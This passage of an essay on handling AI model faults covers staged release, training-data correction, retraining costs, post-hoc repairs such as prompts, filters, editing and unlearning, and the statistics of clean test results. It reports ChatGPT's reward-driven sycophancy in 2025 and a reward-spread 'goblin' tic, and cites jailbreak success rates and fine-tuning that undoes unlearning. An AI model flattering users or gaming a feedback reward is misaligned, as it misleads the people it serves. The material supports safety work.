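OpenAI wanted to improve the model's memory, give it fresher data and make better use of feedback. It added the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Engineers made many versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, report that users in the A/B test preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

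The results of the tests on fixed prompts were good too, but none of those used to decide on the launch measured flattery, even though the model was supposed to avoid it under OpenAI's published rules. The only warnings came from some expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off, and from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. That team set up an internal channel to discuss the problem.

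OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than a few people's unease and finished releasing HH to everyone on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to act. It changed the system prompt, rolled HH back and later called the launch "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the rollback did not remove all the flattery, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too flattering.

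OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes offer an opt-in "alpha" version before launch. It also said it would consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including false statements and personality problems, and would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

In October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering responses. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the same day that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of its measures. Its score on a set of health questions also fell, from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The new version still made fewer errors than the model from August. OpenAI kept its promise to disclose limitations,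 but the increase in factual errors evidently did not stop it from releasing the update.

Both sides cite the 2025 case. People who favour limited release point out that OpenAI's tests found nothing wrong and users exposed the fault in two days. People who favour withholding reply that expert testers had sensed it before release and that OpenAI could have measured it, since Anthropic had developed a test for flattery in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, takes roughly the second position in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, where he writes that the company "hadn't run the right tests".

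The A/B test gives neither side much support. It was a limited release, but its results were misleading, and the fault became obvious only after everybody had the model. This was probably because of how users could respond. In the trial they could click thumbs-up or come back the next day, and flattery encourages both. After the launch they publicly posted whole exchanges that showed ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. An opt-in trial with written comments might have exposed the fault with far fewer people.

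### Consent, slow harms and published weights

One objection to limited release is that it makes users test subjects without asking them. A developer running an A/B test normally picks the participants, and OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Sometimes people learn about a trial only afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's head of growth explained that a change had been a test on around 2% of new sign-ups, though that test seems to have concerned subscription plans rather than a model.

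Defenders of limited release reply that releasing an untried model to everyone exposes more people to the same faults with no more consent. That is a good argument for limited release over a sudden full release, but not over withholding the model. Asking for volunteers is a better answer, and it may be enough when testing a change to the model's tone. It is not enough for medical advice, because a parent who volunteers can't really consent to a child's risk of getting a wrong dose.

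Slow harms are a more serious problem. In 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Still, the finding is a reason to worry about measuring success by whether users return each day, because a version that harmed people by keeping them talking could win an A/B test.

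The journalists also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how common the harm was or how often the chatbot caused it, but OpenAI was poorly placed to find out because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, not distress. In March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person had. OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, only in August.

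The developer would have had difficulty detecting this in a short trial, even if somebody had been looking for it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 10,000 people, that would be seven, some of whom would have shown the same signs without using a chatbot. If a new version raised the number to ten, the developer could not distinguish the increase from chance.

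Defenders of limited release can reply that laboratory tests don't usually last for months either, so harms that develop slowly are a reason to monitor for longer. A developer could keep some users on the old version for comparison, and OpenAI now searches conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm. But finding a harm may conflict with the developer's commercial interests. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

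Finally, nobody can roll back a model whose weights are public. Stability AI, which makes image models, first offered Stable Diffusion only through its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A developer that can prevent leaks can still run a hosted trial before it publishes the weights. The trial will find some faults that appear in ordinary use, but it won't show what happens when people retrain the model for other purposes. OpenAI says a developer should consider this before sharing weights.

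## The view that errors should be corrected in the data and the model retrained

Some people think that when testing or a user reveals an error, the developer should nearly always correct it in the training data. The developer would find the examples that caused the error (the purpose of data attribution methods), correct them, and retrain the model.

People who hold this view mainly argue that a model reproduces what it was trained on. If a developer suppresses a wrong drug dose in one model but leaves it in the data, the next model will learn it too. Other developers' models may also learn it, because developers often train on text that earlier models wrote, as the Olmo team did with many of its fine-tuning responses. Correcting the data helps every later model. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) similarly argues that the money spent on a training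 run produces only one model, while well-prepared data remain useful afterwards.

The other reason is that later training may only cover up a fault. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pre-trained small models with 1.7 billion weights, some on ordinary web text and some on text they had corrected for safety. They then trained all the models to refuse harmful requests, and all did well. But when they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, the attack success rate nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%, for the models pre-trained on ordinary text, and rose only slightly for those pre-trained on corrected text. This is good evidence that the early data matter, at least for small models and for this kind of error.

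### Deleting, relabelling, rewriting and adding

Deleting means removing examples before the model trains on them. It suits material that no user needs, such as private addresses. Developers also delete accurate text about weapons to keep the model from learning it, though their aim there is not to correct an error. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the model's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data. The easiest way to delete is to use a list of forbidden websites or words, but *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that such lists can remove a large amount of data by mistake.

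Relabelling keeps the example and changes its label. A developer can reverse the label on a preference pair or correct the caption of a picture. Pre-training text usually has no labels, but Maini and colleagues added them by inserting a special tag throughout text they had rated as harmful. The model learns to predict the tag near such text, so the developer can later steer it away from continuations that make the tag likely.

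Rewriting keeps the information and changes how the text presents it. For example, Maini and colleagues took a web page showing a postcard of a lynching and had a model turn it into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They produced over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. Nobody can read that much, so any mistakes the rewriting model made probably went into the data.

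Developers can add examples that the data lack, such as calculations of a child's dose by body weight. Maini and colleagues added conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, and then added articles that teach the same lessons.

They combined these corrections step by step and measured the attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning:

| Pre-training data | Attack success rate |
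|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten versions of riskier text | 33.6% |
| The above, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The above, with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The above, with tags on harmful text | About 8% |

Deletion on its own made the model worse. Maini and colleagues think this was because the model had never seen harmful material, so it hadn't learned how to respond to it. The deleted text may also have contained useful knowledge. When the researchers used the tags only while fine-tuning a model pre-trained in the ordinary way, the rate was about 30%, so they had to make this correction early for it to last.

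Deletion worked better in an experiment with images. For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model from scratch on several datasets of about eight million pictures, which contained different proportions of unsafe pictures (violent or sexual ones, for example). They gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of which were meant to produce an unsafe picture. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, 26.4% of the model's outputs were unsafe. This fell to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, and to 16.6% when none were. Deleting the unsafe pictures did not measurably reduce the quality of the outputs. Ordinary prompts produced an unsafe picture about 1% of the time regardless of the training data.

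The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 26.2% unsafe outputs in a dataset of one million and 20.6% in a dataset of eight million. Adding good examples can therefore partly substitute for deleting bad ones.

But the remaining 16.6% is a serious problem for anyone who relies on deletion. Friedrich and colleagues tried a stricter filter, which kept a picture only if four separate classifiers (programs that sort pictures into safe and unsafe) all accepted it, and the rate fell only to 13.6%. They think the model can combine things it learned from safe pictures into an unsafe one. Fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised the cleanest model's rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. It was still safer than the model trained on the most unsafe pictures, but the gap shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

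The two experiments probably gave different results on deletion because a text model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. An image model of this kind draws whatever it can, so it is safer if it has learned less. Neither experiment supports correcting the data once and doing nothing further, since later fine-tuning made both kinds of model less safe.

### What it costs to retrain

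People use "retraining" to mean three things. A developer can retrain from the start, discarding the old weights and repeating every stage. It can retrain from a checkpoint saved before the fault entered. Or it can leave the current model unchanged and correct only the data for the next generation.

Retraining Olmo 3 from the start would mean repeating all 47 days of work on the base model and nine of post-training, at the full $2.75 million. Restarting from a checkpoint can save much of this. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports pre-training a model with 3 billion weights in 40 hours, using 6,300 chip-hours. Some versions instead started from a checkpoint saved before the final phase of training and continued with additional material, which took 12 hours and 1,900 chip-hours, or 30% of the full run. The purpose was not to correct an error, and the models were tiny by commercial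 standards, but the proportions give some idea of the saving.

The saving depends on when the fault entered. If the base model takes *B* days to train, post-training takes *P* days, and the developer restarts when a share *s* of the base training was complete, the retraining takes

$$(1 - s)B + P$$

days. For Olmo 3, a checkpoint from halfway through would give about 33 days instead of 56. Unfortunately, a common error is likely to appear early. If *k* pages contain it and the developer has mixed them randomly into the data, the first one comes on average 1/(*k* + 1) of the way through. A single bad page comes halfway through on average, but with 99 bad pages the first comes after only 1% of the training, and the checkpoint before it saves about half a day. The errors that a model is most likely to learn are therefore the ones for which a pre-training checkpoint helps least.

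Checkpoints are much more useful when the fault entered in post-training, because the developer can keep the base model. The Beam developers trained two models from the same pre-trained checkpoint, one for general ability and one for safety, and then trained a final model to learn from both. If they found a fault in the safety data, they could presumably repeat the safety training without repeating pre-training.

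Developers can also continue training the finished model on new data. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports that this more than halved the computation in many tests, compared with starting again. But those tests trained image classifiers on new data and did not try to remove something false. A model that has learned a wrong dose would still have that dose in its weights when the new training begins, so this approach is closer to repairing the model than to retraining it.

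A developer may also need several attempts, because it doesn't always know which correction will work. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* compared ways of preparing code and mathematics data by continuing the training of a model 15 times. Each run took about a day on 64 chips, and together they used 23,700 chip-hours.

Correcting an error only in the next generation takes little extra computing, since the developer was going to train that model anyway. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* proposes that developers clean their data again for each generation. Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter the data for Llama 3, but nobody has studied the practice systematically. A better model should detect more faults in the data, though it may miss those it has itself. Until the next model is released, users of the current one will still encounter the error, which is more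 acceptable if it is an odd turn of phrase than if it is a wrong dose.

### Goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of an odd turn of phrase. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was strangely overfamiliar, the company checked the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

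The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases users reported, including one calling ovens "filthy little goblins".

OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose system prompt asked for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

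The prompt partly explained this, but goblins were also appearing without it. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI had applied that reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt, which suggests that the habit had spread.

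Fine-tuning data can strengthen such a habit. The reward favoured playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model began to mention goblins more often. When a developer then fine-tunes a model on those responses, it becomes even more likely to mention them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

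OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data containing them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tried it in Codex, the company's coding tool, immediately noticed its references to goblins. OpenAI instead gave the model an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

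The case supports the main argument for correcting data. Retiring the personality reduced references to goblins in one version of GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. Turning off the setting had not removed the goblin references from the training data.

The goblin case also shows how slow this kind of correction can be. About five months after OpenAI first measured the habit, its newest model still had it, and an instruction was the quickest remedy. OpenAI published its account then, so it couldn't report how a model trained on the corrected data behaved. Checking such a model may also be hard. *goblin mode 24 hours later* reports that about an hour of asking GPT models simple questions produced no goblins, although real traffic on LM Arena, a site where people compare models, showed the habit.

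### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. LAION, a nonprofit, published it for research, and companies used it to train image models such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected cases. The Observatory had validated 1,008 of them.

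LAION (2024) reports that it withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada gave it lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from known illegal pictures or their addresses. LAION matched these against hashes it had already computed for its own dataset, so it could find the links without opening them. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. LAION considers 2,236 an upper limit on the number of working links its partners knew about, since many were probably dead.

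LAION released the corrected dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. The new dataset has about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions and comes in two versions. One leaves out about 65 million entries that a classifier and a list of keywords had marked as suspicious, and the other leaves out about 176 million, including most sexual content. People with old copies can compare them with the new list and delete whatever is missing from it. The comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because the removed entries also include millions of harmless ones.

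Correcting the dataset did not change the models already trained on the old version. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images, was easy to download until the day before the corrected dataset came out. The company Runway then removed it from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and called this a planned retirement of old research models. The removal did not delete the copies people already had.

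A model retrained on the corrected dataset might still be able to make pictures of child abuse. Friedrich and colleagues could not legally test this, but their image models made other unsafe pictures without having been trained on examples that the filters recognised. Deleting the links was still right, because pictures of abuse harm the children in them whatever a model learns from them.

### When deletion doesn't apply

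Deleting training examples fixes an error only if those examples caused it, which is not always the case. The flattery in GPT-4o probably came largely from changes to the reward signal, so there was no bad example to delete. In the goblin case there were examples to delete, but the reward had partly produced them. If OpenAI had filtered them out and kept the reward, reinforcement learning would probably have produced new ones. The remedy for a bad reward is to correct it and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the bad reward took effect.

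Deleting training data can't supply missing examples or keep up with facts that change after training. Suppose health authorities lower the recommended dose of a medicine a month after a developer finishes collecting its data. Deleting the old pages, which were correct when written, might stop the model from giving the old dose, but it wouldn't teach the model the new one. The developer could add new pages and date the old ones, but another recommendation may well have changed by the time it finishes retraining. For facts like these, it makes more sense to give the model a current dose table in its system prompt or let it search for one.

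## The view that a finished model can be repaired without full retraining

Supplying a current dose table is one of several ways a developer can correct a model without retraining it from scratch. People who favour such repairs would use them for most errors and retrain only for the few fundamental ones.

Their first argument is that retraining takes too long. A parent who was given the wrong dose tonight needs the right one tomorrow, and retraining even a fairly small model such as Olmo 3 takes about eight weeks. Retraining also produces a different model, which may have faults the old one did not. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that two training runs on the same data give slightly different weights, because chance affects things like the order of the examples. The developer therefore has to repeat all its tests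 on the new model.

Many errors are also tiny compared with the training data. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) collected facts that people had added to or changed in Wikidata, a public database, between February and July 2024, and turned them into 506,035 questions with answers, or 6.9 million tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, about two million times as many. Repeating the full training for so small a correction would be wasteful if a method that needs less computation works.

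### Prompts, filters and retrieval

The smallest repair is to add a sentence to the system prompt. It takes effect almost at once, and the developer can delete it just as quickly. OpenAI did this for both the flattery and the goblins. It suits errors that the model can avoid when told to, such as quoting a dose from memory when it has a table. But models don't always follow instructions, and an instruction can have unintended effects. For example, Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code also lowered a test score by 3%.

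A filter works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. Many filters score each request or response for how likely it is to be harmful and block anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad responses but also blocks more good ones. To correct the wrong dose, a developer could write a narrow output filter that looks for the name of the medicine and withholds any dose above the maximum in a table. This would let correct doses through, but it would miss a dose given in teaspoons if the developer hadn't included that unit.

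Neither repair gives the model much new knowledge. Retrieval is meant to supply it. A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. The developer can then correct a fact by editing a document, without changing the model's weights.

Thede and colleagues compared retrieval with methods that change the weights. They supplied the Wikidata changes in eight batches, in chronological order. Before these updates, existing models answered about 82% of the questions wrongly. Methods designed to edit individual facts worked poorly with so many changes. Retrieval could do better, as could ordinary fine-tuning when the researchers merged the new weights with older ones. However, retrieval requires more computation for each answer because it adds text for the model to process. It also works poorly on questions that combine two facts,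 such as which company makes the product that podcasts are named after.

### Targeted fine-tuning

In targeted fine-tuning, the developer trains the finished model a little further on examples of the behaviour it wants. For the child's dose, these might be a few hundred worked calculations, mixed with ordinary examples so that the model doesn't lose other skills. Unlike an instruction, the correction takes up no space in the prompt.

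Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much a short repair of this kind can do. They had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults, including flattery, unsupported claims and giving in to jailbreaks, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

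$$\frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a held-out test that the agents had never seen.

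However, half an hour is the training time for only one attempt. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and tried roughly 150 methods. At about $4 an hour per agent, this cost at most $960 per fault, not counting the chips. The repair therefore takes days if nobody yet knows which examples will work, but this is still much faster than retraining.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data to correct all ten faults at once in a commercial model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version used only 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The 65% is probably a little high, because it was the best of many attempts to raise the score on that same audit. The researchers did not test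 whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Fine-tuning can also damage behaviour unrelated to the error. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on medical instructions. Three of the models became more vulnerable to one of the two sets of jailbreaks, and the attack success rate for one of them rose from 18.1% to 60.3%. A developer who corrected the dose calculations and then tested only those would have missed this.

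### Editing one stored fact

Model editing aims to change a single fact without changing anything else. It relies on a theory of where models store facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain that each layer of a language model contains two weight matrices (tables of numbers) that together work somewhat like a dictionary. The first turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a key. The second, *W*, turns the key into another list, called a value, which steers the model towards an answer. In "The president of the United States is", the key comes from the word "States".

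If the answer is wrong, an editing program can correct it in four steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the key *k*.
2. Search for a value *v* that makes the right answer as likely as possible.
3. Calculate the difference between that value and the present one, *r* = *v* − *Wk*.
4. Add this matrix to *W*:

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

The bottom of the fraction is an ordinary number, the sum of the squares of the entries in *k*. It cancels when the new matrix meets the key, which leaves the value the editor wanted:

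$$(W + \Delta)k = Wk + r\,\frac{k^{\top}k}{k^{\top}k} = Wk + r = v$$

Δ can have millions of entries, but they all come from two lists, *r* and *k*. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, the simplest kind of low-rank change.

The edit also affects other facts. For a different key *k′*, the value moves by *r* times

$$\frac{k^{\top}k'}{k^{\top}k}$$

If the two keys have nothing in common, this is zero and the other fact stays as it was. If it is 0.1, a tenth of the correction leaks into a fact that nobody wanted to change. Practical editors therefore take a large sample of existing keys, *K*₀, and look for the change that gives the right value for *k* while disturbing the values of the sample as little as possible. With *C* = *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, the answer is

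$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^{\top}C^{-1}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

This is still a rank-one change, but it leaks less into the keys that the model commonly uses.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) reported that an editor called MEND succeeded in 98% of single edits, and in 67% when it made 125 edits at once. Later papers reported nearly perfect scores for newer editors. But *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the tests used in such work were far too easy, because testers fed the model the correct words as it answered and cut it off at the length of the correct answer. When one model had to write its answers unaided, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of its errors, compared with about 96% in earlier work. Asked about the end of April Fools' Day, an edited model gave the right date but kept going, producing "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".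 After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was about 10%.

Liu and colleagues think long series of edits fail because the changes to the weights accumulate. If a method doesn't account for earlier edits, the weight matrix can grow in proportion to their number. Their method calculates, at each step, the change that making all the edits together would have produced, which keeps the growth within a fixed limit. After 10,000 edits to a model with 8 billion weights, about 91% of the corrections held on each of two sets of facts, and general knowledge had declined only slightly since the first thousand edits. But the model kept its original answers to only 8.8% of the unrelated questions in one set and 37.2% in the other. The researchers also counted an edit as successful if the model rated the right answer most probable, which is probably an easier test than requiring the model to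 write the answer in full.

The best results come from a lightly adapted form of ordinary fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) noticed that earlier researchers had fine-tuned a model on one fact until it learned it, then moved to the next, so that later facts overwrote earlier ones. They instead went through all the facts repeatedly, in small groups, and usually changed only one matrix of weights. This took less than a second per fact, while several established editors needed about ten seconds. They then corrected 100,000 facts in a model with 72 billion weights and tested it on answers it wrote itself. It answered 99.8% of questions correctly in their original wording and 57.6% when they were reworded, and its average score on general tests fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. A parent who phrased the question differently might therefore still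 get the old dose, although more varied training examples would probably help.

### Unlearning

Unlearning goes further than the other repairs because it aims to make a model act as if it had never learned certain material. Triantafillou and colleagues trace the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Much of the early work concerned the right to be forgotten under European law.

Some researchers argue that the word "unlearning" now covers two goals. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular examples, so the ideal result is the model that the developer would have got by training without them. "Unlearning" in their stricter sense removes everything the model learned about a subject, including from examples that nobody listed. If 100 web pages give the wrong dose for a medicine, untraining one of them does little, because the model can learn the same dose from the other 99. Unlearning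 should remove the dose altogether, but the developer still has to teach the model the right one. Unlearning therefore suits private or dangerous material better than it suits false facts.

The developer collects a forget set *F*, which contains examples of the unwanted material, and a retain set *R*, which contains material the model should keep. The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts an example. The basic objective, as *SIMU* (2025) gives it, is to make this as small as possible:

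$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}[\ell(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}[\ell(x)]$$

𝔼 means the average over a set. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on *F* while it lowers the loss on *R*. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If training lowers the probability of a word in a dangerous recipe from 50% to 1%, the loss on that word rises from 0.7 to 4.6.

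However, the loss has no upper limit. It is 13.8 at a probability of one in a million, and training can keep raising it long after the model has stopped producing the recipe. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) notes that training can become unstable for this reason. One remedy, negative preference optimisation, compares the model with its original version and weakens the training updates as the unwanted text becomes much less likely than it was in the original.

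Another approach changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer. Let *h* be the representation of a token, *h*₀ its value in the original model, and *u* a fixed random vector. The developer minimises

$$\sum_{t \in F} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{t \in R} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

The first part pushes the unwanted subject towards what is effectively noise, and the second keeps everything else unchanged. The number *c* sets the length of the noise vector, and α sets how strongly the developer protects the rest. According to *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), the later layers then can't recover the unwanted information from the noise.

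Repairing a finished model without full retraining can damage its other abilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes removing knowledge of hacking from a model with 8 billion weights. The model's score on hacking questions fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, not far above guessing, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 65.1% to 52.8%. The researchers avoided much of this damage by removing from each update the directions that much of the model's other knowledge shares. The hacking score then fell about as far, but the MMLU score fell only to 64.1%.

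The developer also has to know what to put in the forget set. Sasaki and colleagues had one small model unlearn 40,000 harmful examples. It then gave no harmful answers to one set of plain harmful requests, but 21% of jailbreaks still worked. They reduced that figure to zero by instead training the model to keep its medical knowledge and forget everything else. Its average score on medical questions barely changed, from 36.7% to 36.1%. The protection was partly a filter, because the system returned a fixed refusal when the model's predictions were close to random. This method could suit a hospital's chatbot, but not a general assistant, which needs broader knowledge.

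### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Speed | Cost | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes | A slightly longer prompt for every request | Behaviour that an instruction can describe | Can change other responses |
| Filter | Hours for a simple rule, longer for a new classifier | An extra check on every request | Text that the filter recognises | Blocks some harmless requests |
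| Retrieval | Minutes per document, once the search works | More text to read for each answer | Facts in the documents | Errors in a document can reach the answer |
| Targeted fine-tuning | Half an hour per attempt, days to find a good method | Training and retesting | Habits and skills | Can weaken unrelated behaviour |
| Editing | From under a second to about ten seconds per fact | Very little computing, plus retesting | Single facts | Can change unrelated answers |
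| Unlearning | One further round of training | Training, retesting and two sets of data | A whole subject | Can reduce general knowledge |

The first three repairs are quick to make but add to the cost of every request, which matters for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The last three add no cost once finished, but they change weights that the model also uses for other things, so the developer has to test the repaired model more widely before releasing it. The two groups work well together, because a developer can block the wrong dose immediately and take a week over the fine-tuning.

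### Whether hiding a fault is enough

Critics of these repairs argue that they mostly hide a fault. Prompts and filters plainly do, since they leave the wrong dose in the weights, and a clever request may bring it out. Repairs to the weights can also hide a fault. After Sasaki and colleagues' model had unlearned thousands of harmful examples, a fifth of the jailbreaks still worked on it, and a little further training can bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. If the developer doesn't change the training data, the next model may learn the fault again, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblins.

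Defenders reply that a hidden fault may do no harm if the developer controls access to the model. Users of a hosted chatbot can't change its weights or switch off its filters. If one of them finds a way around a repair, the developer can see it in the logs and repair the model again. If the parent gets the right answer, it makes no difference to the child whether the wrong one survives in the weights. I find this convincing for most factual errors, provided the developer also corrects the data for the next model.

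The reply doesn't work for models whose weights are public. Xiao and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can undo unlearning with a small amount of fine-tuning, and deleting a system prompt or a filter is even easier. The reply is also weak when the hidden material is itself the problem. If someone asks a company to erase their medical records, a model that no longer mentions the records but still contains them doesn't meet the request.

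Even with a hosted model, the developer can accidentally undo a repair. Developers routinely keep training their models after release, and fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks sometimes reverses unlearning. A developer whose repair only hides a fault therefore has to test for that fault again after every update.

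## How much a clean test result can show

A developer who retests a model after every update will often get a clean result, meaning the grader finds no failures. People who would withhold a model until it passes its tests treat this as grounds for release, while those who favour limited release reply that the test was probably too small to show much. Who is right depends mainly on how rare the failure is relative to the size of the test.

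### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, and that a developer tests it on *n* prompts chosen independently. The chance of a clean result is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Statisticians then ask how high *p* could be before a clean result became surprising, which by convention means a chance of less than 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

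For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a model passes every prompt in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of prompts. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result on it gives an upper bound of about 0.6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The probability that the true rate is below 0.57% also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

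The rule is familiar in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 paper by Eypasch and colleagues, who wanted doctors to report an upper bound on the rate of complications that had not yet occurred. A surgeon with no complications in 30 operations can claim only that the complication rate is below about 10%.

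A few failures considerably increase the number of trials a test needs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns programs that control simulated machines, calculates how many trials it takes to show with 90% confidence that a program fails less than 5% of the time: 45 if no trial fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do.

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 520 prompts will miss it about 99.5% of the time, but a service with ten million conversations a day will produce it about 100 times a day. The same test would miss a failure that occurs once in 100 conversations only 0.5% of the time, so both sides of the dispute are right about some failures.

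### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

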